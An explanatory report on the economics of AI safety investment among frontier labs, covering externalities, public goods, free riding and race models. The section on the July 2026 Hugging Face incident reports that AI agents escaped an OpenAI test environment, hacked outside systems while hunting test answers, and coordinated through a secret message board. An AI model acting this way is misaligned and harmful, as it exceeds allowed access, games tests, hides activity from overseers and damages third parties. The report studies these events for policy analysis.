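# Safety Investment Externalities in AI: What One Lab's Caution Does for Its Competitors, and What Slowing Down Changes

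## What is a safety externality, and what can caution mean for an AI lab?

A safety externality is an effect that one organisation's choice about safety has on people who took no part in the choice. For example, a chemical plant's neighbours bear part of the risk of an accident, so they are safer if the plant fits better valves, although they paid nothing. Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) affect the public in a similar way and, less obviously, one another. A company that tests its models for longer or develops them more slowly bears the expense and loses ground to its rivals, but those rivals get some of the benefit.

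This report concerns frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models of their time. American frontier labs include Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, all of which signed a voluntary White House accord on safety controls in September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

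These labs share one risk because the worst accident would also harm companies that didn't cause it. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan models competing labs and assumes that a catastrophe at any of them, such as a loss of control over its AI, destroys the commercial stake of every lab. Fudenberg and Koh make the same assumption for two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where a single disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The assumption is strong. Many smaller accidents would hurt only one lab's customers and reputation, and might even send business to its rivals.

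### Hazard and catastrophe probability

Two quantities describe a risk of this sort over time. The hazard is the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has happened yet. The catastrophe probability is the chance that one happens at some point in the period considered. Hazards add up from month to month. Probabilities do not, since a later month matters only if the earlier ones passed safely. With H for the accumulated hazard, the catastrophe probability is

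P = 1 − e^(−H).

A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives H = 0.12. The resulting catastrophe probability is about 11 percent, slightly less than the 12 percent you get by adding the monthly figures. The difference is large at higher levels. Gan's main scenario has a catastrophe probability of 75 percent, which corresponds to an accumulated hazard of about 1.39. Halving that hazard lowers the probability to 50 percent, not 37.5. Nobody has measured such a hazard for AI, and Gan presents the figures as inputs to a scenario.

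The hazards of different labs also add up. Suppose three labs each contribute a third of that 1 percent a month, and one of them removes its whole contribution. The probability of catastrophe over the year then falls from about 11.3 to 7.7 percent. It falls equally for the lab that paid for the reduction, the two that did not, and everyone else. The careful lab is still exposed to the hazards the other two create.

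### Externalities and public goods

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than whoever decides to take it. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, gives the two standard cases, pollution and research. A polluter produces too much because it ignores the costs to people nearby. Firms do too little research because others also learn from the results, and the firm paying for the work doesn't count that benefit.

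A lab's safety choices can count as a negative or a positive externality, depending on the industry behaviour they are compared with. A lab that speeds up in a careful industry creates a negative externality by imposing hazard on the others, while one that slows down in a fast industry creates a positive externality by benefiting them. The calculation is the same, but the choice of baseline affects who should pay, because the classic remedy, which Helbling traces to the British economist Arthur Pigou in 1920, is to tax those who do harm and subsidise those who do good.

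Harm from an AI product is an externality when it falls on people who didn't buy the product, but not when it falls on customers, who can stop buying it or sue. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, illustrate the distinction with a recall of Volkswagen cars with a possible brake fault, which endangers both the driver, who bought the car, and pedestrians, who did not. AI can harm many people who are not customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions victims of intimate images generated without their consent, and adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

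A catastrophe that also destroys the lab responsible is an in-between case. The lab has its own reason to avoid it, but that reason is too weak. In Gan's model, a lab in an industry of three counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds. What is best for the labs together also differs from what is best for society, because even three labs acting as one would count only their own stakes, and most of what a catastrophe could destroy belongs to other people.

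A public good is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and that others cannot easily be kept from using. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, compares public goods with goods that meet only one of these conditions. Ocean fish are open to all, but each catch leaves fewer. A satellite network can serve one more user at no loss to the others, but its owner can exclude people. A stable climate meets both conditions. So does a lower chance of an AI catastrophe, because no lab can lower it for itself alone and one lab's benefit takes nothing from another's. The work that lowers the chance is not always a public good, since a lab can keep a safety method secret.

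### Three labs and a safeguard

Free riding means benefiting from what others contribute without contributing a share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* lists three conditions that encourage it: each group member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, a member loses more by contributing than they gain from it, and one member's decision has little effect on what the others decide.

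A small example with invented numbers meets all three. Three equal labs can each buy a safeguard for their own models. Each safeguard costs its buyer 10 and reduces every lab's expected loss (the size of the loss times its probability) by 6. The table shows a lab's outcome based on its own choice and how many of the other two buy.

| | Neither other lab buys | One other lab buys | Both other labs buy |
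|---|---|---|---|
| The lab buys | −4 | +2 | +8 |
| The lab does not buy | 0 | +6 | +12 |

A lab that buys alone pays 10, gets back 6 and ends at minus 4. If all three buy, each gets back three times 6, pays 10 and ends at plus 8. A lab that free rides on two buyers ends at plus 12. In every column the lab is better off by 4 if it does not buy, so none of them buys and all three end at zero when they could each have had 8. This is a three-player prisoner's dilemma. Nobody free rides in that outcome, because nobody has bought anything, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the incentive to free ride can stop a good from being produced at all.

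The trouble lies in the gap between 6 and 18. One safeguard is worth 18 to the industry, well above its price, and only 6 to the lab that pays. If it saved each lab more than 10, every lab would buy on its own account. If it saved each less than about 3.3, it would not be worth buying even for the three together. (Counting the public's losses as well would lower that second threshold.)

The result also depends on assumptions that the real industry may not meet.

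Suppose the stakes are unequal and one lab has twice as much to lose, so that each safeguard saves it 12. It now gains 2 by buying a safeguard alone, while the other two labs gain 6 each without buying one. Blomquist and colleagues use the political scientist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors with enough at stake to provide a public good whatever others do. They are writing about states, but a dominant lab could be in the same position.

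Real labs make this choice more than once. If it came up every year, and the other two labs stopped buying once one had cheated, the cheat would gain 4 in the first year and lose 8 in every year after it. For this reason, Askell and colleagues warn that one-shot games make the prospects for cooperation look worse than they are. The small number of labs may also help, as David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot.

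*No penalty.* Any fine above 4 for going without the safeguard reverses the choice in every column.

*No private reward for safety.* Any reward above 4 for safety has the same effect. Companies do get rewards for safety, since customers may pay more for a safer product, a good record protects against lawsuits, and some people prefer to work for a careful employer. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that rival companies took more interest in the practice once candidates gave them this reason. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage with some sympathy in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but worries that candidates may cite the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

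*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several others compete to sell products built on it. Competition generally leads the sellers to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The model provider, such as a frontier lab, may still invest too little, because it does not receive the full value of its investment. The paper's examples of safety problems are toxic output, misuse and misinformation, which customers have some chance of noticing. But customers have hardly any way to tell whether a lab has cut the risk of losing control of a future model from 2 percent to 1 percent.

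### Three kinds of caution

In practice, a lab can be careful in quite different ways, though the example treats caution only as an expense. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing, or obliged, to hold it back when something looks wrong. For the economics, it helps to separate three kinds of caution: doing more safety work at the same speed, slowing capability research, and holding back a finished model. They differ in what the lab gives up and in how its rivals gain.

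Safety effort is the money, staff and computing power that a lab puts into making its models less likely to cause harm. In Gan's model, a lab divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research, and at full speed the shares are 45, 50 and 5 percent. If the lab doubles the safety share to 10 percent and leaves capability research at 50, the share for customers falls to 40 percent, so the lab loses revenue but keeps its pace. Its rivals benefit from the lower hazard without gaining ground in the race, and they may also learn from the lab's safety research if it publishes the findings.

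Slower capability research means training stronger models later or with less computing power. Pacing, a term popularized by Amodei's 2026 essays, means holding capability progress below the fastest possible speed so that safety work can keep up. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. A lab gives up little by endorsing a slower pace, but if it does slow down, it loses part of its lead, the distance in months or in capability between it and the next lab. A smaller lead reduces its chance at the prize, the commercial gain that goes to whichever lab becomes the market leader.

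Here rivals gain twice, and the two gains differ in kind. The lower hazard benefits everyone. The better odds of winning the prize are a transfer: whatever the rivals gain, the slower lab loses, and the public is no safer for it. In late November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would put off pretraining its next model, the long first stage that gives a model its basic abilities, by at least six weeks. Against a lead of a few months that is a real concession, though a partial one, since smaller-scale research went on in the meantime. OpenAI, which paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, said that its pause had come at a competitive cost, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

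A lab that holds back a finished model has already paid for the training and taken the risks that came with it. It now gives up sales, and customers may settle in with a competitor. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter piece hostile to Anthropic, cites a post by Amodei about one such decision. Anthropic withheld its model Mythos for about four months, until June 2026, and by his account this probably used up a good part of a lead of several months. This is the company's own estimate of what it gave up. Withholding a model also gives narrower protection than slowing research. It prevents outsiders from misusing the model, but does little about the dangers of using it inside the lab or of training the next one.

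How much a lab loses by delaying depends on the advantage of being first. Askell and colleagues point out that the first company into a market can tie customers to its product and secure scarce talent and hardware, but that a later entrant can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Where the advantage of being first is small, labs lose little by slowing down or holding back, and they face less pressure to cut corners on safety.

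Actual decisions often mix the three. During its delay, Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, security and monitoring, with more than a hundred other employees to follow, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). This increased safety effort and also slowed research, because it took engineers off capability work. The company also introduced a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable. The rule holds a finished model back from the lab's own researchers to slow that research.

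## Is one lab's safety work a public good for its competitors?

Safety work has several products, and competitors can use only some of them. If a lab publishes a new way to test models for deception, any rival can run the test. If it puts a filter on its chatbot, rivals can't use the filter, but they still benefit when it prevents an accident that would have hurt them too. The table sorts five products by who can use them and what they need to use them.

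| Product of safety work | Can rivals use it? | Can the lab keep them out? | What does a rival pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods and findings | Yes | No | Staff and computing power to apply them, and sometimes a slower or less helpful model |
| Unpublished methods | Only if the lab shares them or they leak | Yes, at least for a while | A place in a sharing arrangement, or the cost of repeating the research |
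| Safeguards on the lab's own models | No | Yes | The full price of building its own |
| Prevention of an accident that would hurt the whole industry | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Reliability that customers pay for | No | Yes | The price of matching it, or lost sales |

Published findings and the prevention of industry-wide accidents are fully public goods. The other products of safety work are at least partly private, so a lab's safety budget is a poor measure of what it does for its competitors. Anthropic, for example, said that about 6 percent of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. That figure excludes staff and doesn't measure how much of the work rivals could use.

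### Research that rivals can read, and research they cannot

A lab that publishes a finding cannot stop its rivals from using it. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to probe other models for bad behaviour. Competitors can download Petri and run it on their own models.

Applying a published method can still be expensive. In early 2025 Anthropic described its constitutional classifiers, filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. By the company's figures, the first version added 23.7 percent to the computing power needed to run the model and made it refuse an extra 0.38 percent of everyday traffic. A rival that copied this version would avoid the research expense but still pay for the extra computing on every answer it sold. Askell and colleagues describe two other tradeoffs that free knowledge does not remove. A speed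 limit makes a self-driving car safer but slower, and a company that refuses to build a certain facial recognition system gives up the revenue.

A lab can therefore free ride on another lab's safety research, but it has to implement that research itself. If it doesn't use a published safety method, it gains nothing from the method and remains as dangerous to other labs as before.

Gan's inputs allow a rough estimate of how much a lab could gain from a competitor's published safety research. In the model, a lab that puts 5 percent of its computing power into safety research for a year multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by about 0.36. Half of this learning needs no dedicated computing power, so a lab that dedicated none would still multiply its hazard by about 0.60. If the first lab published everything, and the second could apply it all without spending anything, the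 second would also get to 0.36 without dedicating any computing power to safety research. This extends Gan's main scenario, in which every lab spends the same 5 percent. It also ignores the running costs and the possibility that a lab with safer methods would speed up.

Gan finds that if every lab immediately published its capability findings, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. Publishing only safety findings leaves capability research private, so labs keep competing for the prize.

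An unpublished method is what economists call a club good, because its owner decides who can use it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, works partly on this basis. In March 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Labs outside the forum are not entitled to that information.

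In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests that each had run on the other's public models, using its own tests. Outsiders learned how the models performed, even where the companies did not release the tests.

Labs have a commercial reason to keep safety research private, and sometimes a safety reason too, because some of it may also help make models more capable. Better ways to see inside a model, for example, may help developers both supervise it and build a stronger one. Blomquist and colleagues, in their 2025 paper for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and its partners, call this the "safety-capability paradox". The paper lists some work that a lab can separate from capability research fairly cleanly, including tools that detect harmful content, testing protocols, incident response plans, and shutdown mechanisms. Other work is much harder to separate,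 such as research on getting advanced models to do what their developers intend, or on supervising models too capable for people to check unaided.

This makes it hard to judge a lab that withholds its safety research. It may be preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities, protecting its lead, or both. Blomquist and colleagues also describe the opposite problem, "safety-washing", in which labs present capability work as safety work. They suggest that labs could share research through trusted intermediaries, or release the main principles of a method without the sensitive details. They also note that open publication has historically been the norm in AI research and that findings tend to influence the whole field eventually, so secrecy may not last long.

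### Safeguards, accidents and reliability

Safeguards on a lab's own models help competitors only by reducing the chance of an accident that would affect them too. This benefit is doubtful when the threat is deliberate misuse. If one company's chatbot refuses to help with a cyberattack, the attacker can try another's. A lab with strict filters may therefore send its worst users to the competitor with the weakest filters, and total harm may hardly change.

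Preventing an accident that would hurt every lab is the clearest public good of the five. Rivals benefit without adopting anything or even knowing that the accident almost happened. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish this good from the resources that produce it, which include computing power, research funding and specialist staff. These resources are scarce, and an engineer who works on one lab's safety is not available to another.

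Reliability is at the other end of the scale. A company that sells a model for processing insurance claims gets paid for making fewer mistakes, and its competitors have to match it or lose customers. Blomquist and colleagues count reliability improvements among the safety work that improves a system's performance. Labs would therefore do much of this work anyway, and it does little to offset the shortage of safety work that customers cannot see.

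### Sum, weakest link and best shot

So far the question has been who can use one lab's work. It also matters how the work of several labs combines. The economist Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that theories of public goods had traditionally just added up what each person contributed, and that other rules are common in practice. Write x₁, x₂ and x₃ for three contributions and X for the amount of the public good that results:

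- Sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + x₃
- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, x₃)
- Best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, x₃)

When people fill sandbags, their contributions combine as a sum. On an island where each farmer maintains a stretch of sea wall, the rule is weakest link, because the lowest stretch decides whether the fields flood. When several laboratories look for a vaccine, the rule is best shot if the best vaccine is all anybody needs. With contributions of 2, 3 and 7, the sum is 12, the weakest link is 2 and the best shot is 7. Raising the lowest contribution from 2 to 3 increases the sum to 13 and the weakest link to 3, but leaves the best shot at 7.

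The rule also changes the incentive to free ride. Suppose the three labs can again each buy a safeguard for 10, but the safeguards work only if all three labs have one, in which case each lab saves 18. If both of its rivals have bought one, a lab gains 8 by buying and nothing by holding out, so it buys. It can't free ride because the protection fails without it. But a lab may still hold out if it doesn't trust both rivals to buy, since it loses its 10 if either of them doesn't.

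Under best shot, suppose any one of three labs can develop a method that saves every lab 18, and developing it twice adds nothing. If the method costs 10 to develop, each lab would develop it if no other lab would, but would rather wait for another to do so, because the developer gains 8 while the others gain 18 each. If it costs 20, no lab develops it alone, although the three would save 54 in total.

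Hirshleifer concluded that public goods are underprovided considerably less under weakest link than under the sum rule, and more under best shot. He used this to explain why disasters tend to bring out unselfish behaviour, as a community's survival may then depend on each person doing their part. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the theory in experiments where people contributed one after another. The results strongly confirmed the prediction that free riding is lowest under weakest link and highest under best shot. The players were not companies competing for a market, so the experiments support the ranking but don't show how much free riding to expect among AI labs.

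Research knowledge is close to a best-shot good. Once one lab finds a dangerous flaw in a training method, every lab can avoid it, and a second lab that finds the same flaw adds little beyond confirmation. Blomquist and colleagues classify fundamental advances as best-shot goods, including methods for proving mathematically that a system behaves as specified. They infer that it makes sense to concentrate resources on a few key problems, provided the solutions then reach everyone. The category fits imperfectly because labs that study different problems produce findings that add to one another, and a method developed on one company's models may need work before it suits another's.

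According to the paper, safety standards are closer to a sum because they need broad participation. Without it, developers may move to places with looser rules. Filters against misuse are closer to a weakest link, at least when attackers can choose among models.

If this sorting is right, free riding should be worst for published safety research, because it is an open good and falls under the rule that most rewards waiting. Labs still publish a good deal of it. Publishing a method can improve a company's reputation and help it recruit, and some lab leaders presumably want their competitors to be safer.

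### Three labs with risks of 5, 5 and 20 percent

People often describe an AI catastrophe as a weakest-link problem, since one lab's failure is enough to harm everybody. Suppose, for illustration, that two careful labs each have a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, and a careless one has a 20 percent chance. If the risks are independent, the probability that all three labs get through safely is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.722, so the probability of a catastrophe is 27.8 percent, compared with 20 percent from the careless lab alone.

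The table gives this total and three changes to it. For comparison, the last column shows the result under a strict weakest-link rule, where only the most dangerous lab counts.

| | Independent risks | Strict weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 27.8% | 20% |
| One careful lab goes to zero | 24.0% | 20% |
| Both careful labs go to zero | 20.0% | 20% |
| The careless lab halves its risk | 18.8% | 10% |

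If one careful lab becomes perfectly safe, the total risk falls by 3.8 percentage points. Halving the careless lab's risk lowers the total by 9.0 points, more than making both careful labs perfectly safe would. It is probably cheaper too, because halving a 20 percent risk may only require methods the other labs already use, while going from 5 percent to zero means ruling out every possible accident.

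Still, when the risks are independent, the total risk is closer to a sum than to a weakest link. Adding the three probabilities would give 30 percent at the start, 25 with one careful lab at zero, and 20 with the careless lab at half, all within about two points of the correct figures. Taking one percentage point off the careless lab's risk lowers the total by 0.90 points, and taking one off a careful lab's lowers it by 0.76, so it matters only a little which lab makes a small improvement. The careless lab matters so much mainly because it has more risk to remove.

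The problem would be closer to a true weakest link if the gap between the labs were wider or if their models failed in the same circumstances. With risks of 1, 1 and 20 percent, the total is 21.6 percent, and a careful lab that eliminates its own risk lowers the total only to 20.8 percent. If the careful labs' models would fail only in circumstances where the careless lab's model also fails, the total is 20 percent and the last column of the table applies exactly. Some overlap seems likely because labs train their models in broadly similar ways. The more overlap there is, the less a careful lab gains by perfecting its own safeguards.

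Either way, a careful lab has a selfish reason to help a careless one. In the example with independent risks, the careful lab gains more than twice as much when the careless lab halves its risk as when the careful lab eliminates its own. If a published method would achieve this, giving it away could be the careful lab's best safety investment. But the careless lab has to adopt the method. It has not made a 9-point improvement that it could have made for its own benefit, which suggests that a lack of knowledge may not be the only obstacle.

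Blomquist and colleagues warn that calling safety a global public good could dilute responsibility, because the few companies and states that develop the most advanced AI may feel little obligation if the duty belongs to everyone. It could even discourage private investment, if companies expect to bear the costs of research and then have to share the results. The calculation doesn't support dividing the duty equally, because most of the risk comes from one of the three labs, even though all three benefit from a lower total.

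### The Hugging Face incident and its effect on other labs

An accident at one company can change the rules for its whole industry. Blomquist and colleagues cite the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, which led to safety improvements across the United States and eventually contributed to international standards. In AI, the best-known case so far is a cyberattack in July 2026.

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of an OpenAI test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI models. According to Hindustan Times, the agents were looking for answers to a test and exploited previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents were responsible. Two months later, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was still the most serious example of unexpected behaviour the company had seen (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI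 Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

Hugging Face was the direct victim, and the agents also got into other companies' systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI had to investigate and later paused some of its training. OpenAI (2026) said it was working with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, and with the independent research organisations METR and Redwood Research.

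Competitors can learn from the investigation without bearing the losses that OpenAI and the victims did. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Any lab that runs similar tests can now read how the agents used a secret message board to work together, and which warning signs OpenAI missed.

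But the lesson is incomplete, because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, and Axios reports that the warning signs began weeks before the breach. For that earlier period, competitors must rely mainly on OpenAI's account of its own mistakes.

The harm to other labs is harder to establish. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic told potential investors that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI could trigger broad reputational damage", along with a public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if its own models were not the cause. But companies selling shares have to disclose potential risks, and they list them liberally, so we can't tell from this statement how exposed Anthropic is to other labs' accidents. If OpenAI had an accident, some of its customers might also move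 to Anthropic, which would offset part of Anthropic's loss.

An investigation by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, seems at first to be a better example. On 30 September the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The news followed a summer of escaped agents, but the timing alone does not show that OpenAI's accident led to the investigation of its competitors.

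The order of events does not support this. The agency opened the investigation "this summer", according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, began it before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, according to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*, which draws on a Reuters report. The disclosure cannot have been the reason for opening the investigation, though it may have made it broader or more urgent. The FTC has not given enough detail to show whether it did. Anthropic had also reported cyberattacks by its own agents, according to CBS News, so not all the scrutiny it faces comes from OpenAI's conduct.

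Whatever prompted it, the investigation is still evidence that labs share the burden of regulation. NDTV Profit expects the FTC to demand information and testimony from executives at the leading labs, and to examine METR as well. A lab with a good record will have to spend time and pay legal fees to respond, much like a lab with a bad one.

When one lab's accident also harms its competitors, each lab has a reason to care about the others' safety, but it may also have less reason to pay for its own. If the public and regulators cannot tell a careful lab from a careless one, they suspect both equally after an accident, and the careful lab gets less for the money it spent. Detailed accident reports and independent tests can reduce this problem by showing outsiders which lab did what.

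## Why might competing labs invest less in safety than they would jointly choose?

Labs would be tempted to free ride on each other's safety work even if they didn't compete. Competition adds another problem, because a lab that spends on safety may fall behind one that doesn't. If every lab cuts its safety work to keep up, they can all end up less safe than any of them wanted, with none ahead of where it would have been otherwise.

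In economic models, racing means that each lab chooses the speed that suits it best, given what its rivals do. In these models, a lab must give up some safety to go faster. The models differ mainly in who suffers if something goes wrong.

### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a fixed capability c and makes one decision, its safety level s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level.

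The model also includes enmity, written e, which is how much a team minds a rival winning. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. A team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. The best team then wins, with a safety level of

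s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1.

The formula comes from the second team's choice. That team can let the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e) to it, or cut its own safety to just below s − Δ and win, which is worth about s − Δ. The leader can raise its safety s only until the two options are worth the same, where s(1 − e) = s − Δ, so s = Δ/e.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the winner's safety is 0.6, so there is a 40 percent chance of disaster. If the leader tried to be completely safe, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.7. Winning that way would be worth 0.7 to the second team, while letting the leader win would be worth 0.5. So the leader cuts its safety to 0.6. The second team then gets 0.3 whether it overtakes or lets the leader win, so it has no reason to overtake.

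Both teams would have preferred that the leader win with complete safety. The leader's expected payoff would have been 1 instead of 0.6, and the second team's 0.5 instead of 0.3. But the second team can't credibly promise to stay behind, so the leader accepts a 40 percent chance of disaster.

Adding more teams makes this worse because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. The paper's formula gives these average chances of disaster when each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

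| Number of teams | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 67% |
| 3 | 53% | 75% |
| 5 | 67% | 83% |

The average lead shrinks from a third of the range with two teams to a sixth with five. If capabilities varied twice as widely, the effect would be the same as halving enmity, because leads would be larger and cutting safety would decide fewer races. (The figures also change with what the teams know about one another.)

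The percentages are high because the model penalizes safety so heavily. Each unit of safety lowers a team's score by the same amount, and even the smallest lead guarantees a win. An online post, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, examines a similar model in which two players with equal resources divide them between safety and capabilities. It argues that unrealistic assumptions produce the safety race, and removes some of them.

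A smoother contest gives a milder result. Suppose two labs are equally safe and a small cut in safety only improves a lab's odds of winning. With the payoffs that Armstrong and colleagues use, the cut pays if

(relative rise in the chance of winning) × e > (relative fall in the chance that the lab's AI is safe).

Suppose a cut in safety raises the lab's chance of winning from 50 to 52 percent, a relative rise of 4 percent, and lowers the chance that its AI is safe from 90 to 88 percent, a relative fall of 2.2 percent. With an enmity of 1, the lab makes the cut. With an enmity of 0.5, the 4 percent gain counts for only 2 percent, which is less than the 2.2 percent loss, so the lab doesn't make the cut. Whether real labs are under pressure to cut corners therefore depends on how much speed they would gain, and in these models that amount is assumed rather than measured.

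### A repeated choice between SAFE and UNSAFE

In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), labs play a game over many rounds. In each round, a lab plays SAFE, or plays UNSAFE and moves faster. The table shows what a lab earns per round in the version that human players later played in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026).

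| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Lab plays SAFE | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Lab plays UNSAFE | 2.4 | 2.0 |

These numbers come from dividing a benefit of 4 between the two labs in proportion to their speeds (1 for SAFE and 1.5 for UNSAFE), then subtracting 1 from a SAFE lab's share for its precautions. A lab earns 1.4 more per round by choosing UNSAFE, whatever its rival does. Two UNSAFE labs also earn more per round than two SAFE ones, so at this stage neither has a reason to regret the choice.

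A lab that always plays UNSAFE has probability p of a setback in which it loses everything it has earned, and a lab that plays UNSAFE half the time has half that probability. The lab that finishes first wins a large prize, which labs share if they tie.

When the prize is close and much larger than the earnings from each round, two thresholds for p describe the game. In both, s now stands for how fast an UNSAFE lab moves relative to a SAFE one.

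Two SAFE labs get half the prize each. Two UNSAFE labs also get half each, s times sooner, but each keeps it only with probability 1 − p. Per unit of time, the labs do better if both are safe when 1 > s(1 − p), or

p > 1 − 1/s.

A lab deciding alone, with no idea what its rival will do, faces a different comparison. If it plays SAFE, it gets half the prize against a SAFE rival and nothing against an UNSAFE one. If it plays UNSAFE, it gets the whole prize against a SAFE rival and half against an UNSAFE one, s times sooner and with probability 1 − p. Giving both kinds of rival equal odds, SAFE is better only when

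p > 1 − 1/(3s).

Han and colleagues simulate a population whose members tend to copy whoever is doing better. Safe play spreads above the second threshold, and unsafe play spreads below it. With s = 1.5, the thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. The paper calls the range between them the dilemma zone, where unsafe play takes over even though the players would be better off if everyone were safe. Below 33 percent, going fast is better even for the players as a group.

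A smaller speed advantage doesn't remove the dilemma. If UNSAFE labs are only 10 percent faster, the zone runs from about 9 to 70 percent, because a slightly faster lab still takes the whole prize. Much of the result depends on that assumption, as in the 2013 model.

The length of the race also matters. If the prize is very far away, the earnings from each round count for more, and safe play can prevail at a setback probability of 60 percent, where unsafe play would prevail in a short race. The paper also finds cases in which encouraging risk would improve welfare, but it defines welfare as the average benefit to the players, which excludes people outside the race.

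The setback in this game harms only the lab that was careless, so a careless rival can hurt a careful lab only by winning the prize. The externality is therefore weaker than in Gan's model, where the labs share a catastrophe, and the dilemma comes almost entirely from competition for the prize.

Han and colleagues report that their results stay the same when an accident also sets back the competitors. This is likely because the prize makes up nearly all of the payoff in a short race, so a safe lab that loses the race has little left for an accident to destroy. A real lab in second place would still have a business to lose, and its employees would have much more at stake than the business.

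### Racing when success is worse than nothing

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which a catastrophe, or "doom", would harm every firm. The firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes doom but also delays AGI.

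If more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry spends more of it on speed and doom becomes more likely. A firm with rivals benefits from going faster partly because it can win in place of one of them, so it puts a larger share of its resources into speed than a firm with no rivals would.

Suppose the pool is 120 units. Two firms get 60 each and put 40 percent into speed, so together they spend 48 on speed and each has 36 left for safety. If four firms get 30 each and put half into speed, total spending on speed rises to 60, and whichever firm wins has only 15 units of safety work behind it. (These numbers are invented, and they assume that firms don't share their safety research. If they did, the winner could draw on more than its own 15.)

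The assumption of a fixed pool suits some resources better than others. Advanced chips and experienced researchers are scarce, at least for a few years, so some of those a new lab gets would otherwise have gone to existing labs. But a new lab can also bring in money from investors who would not have backed the others. The result for a fixed pool therefore doesn't directly apply when a new competitor also makes the pool larger.

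In the model, a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms race anyway.

In a second invented example, a safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, while every firm loses 100 if doom occurs, whichever firm caused it. The chance of doom rises with the number of firms.

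| Number of firms | Chance of doom | Value to a firm if it builds AGI first | Value to the firm if a rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | +40 | −30 |
| 3 | 45% | +10 | −45 |
| 4 | 60% | −20 | −60 |

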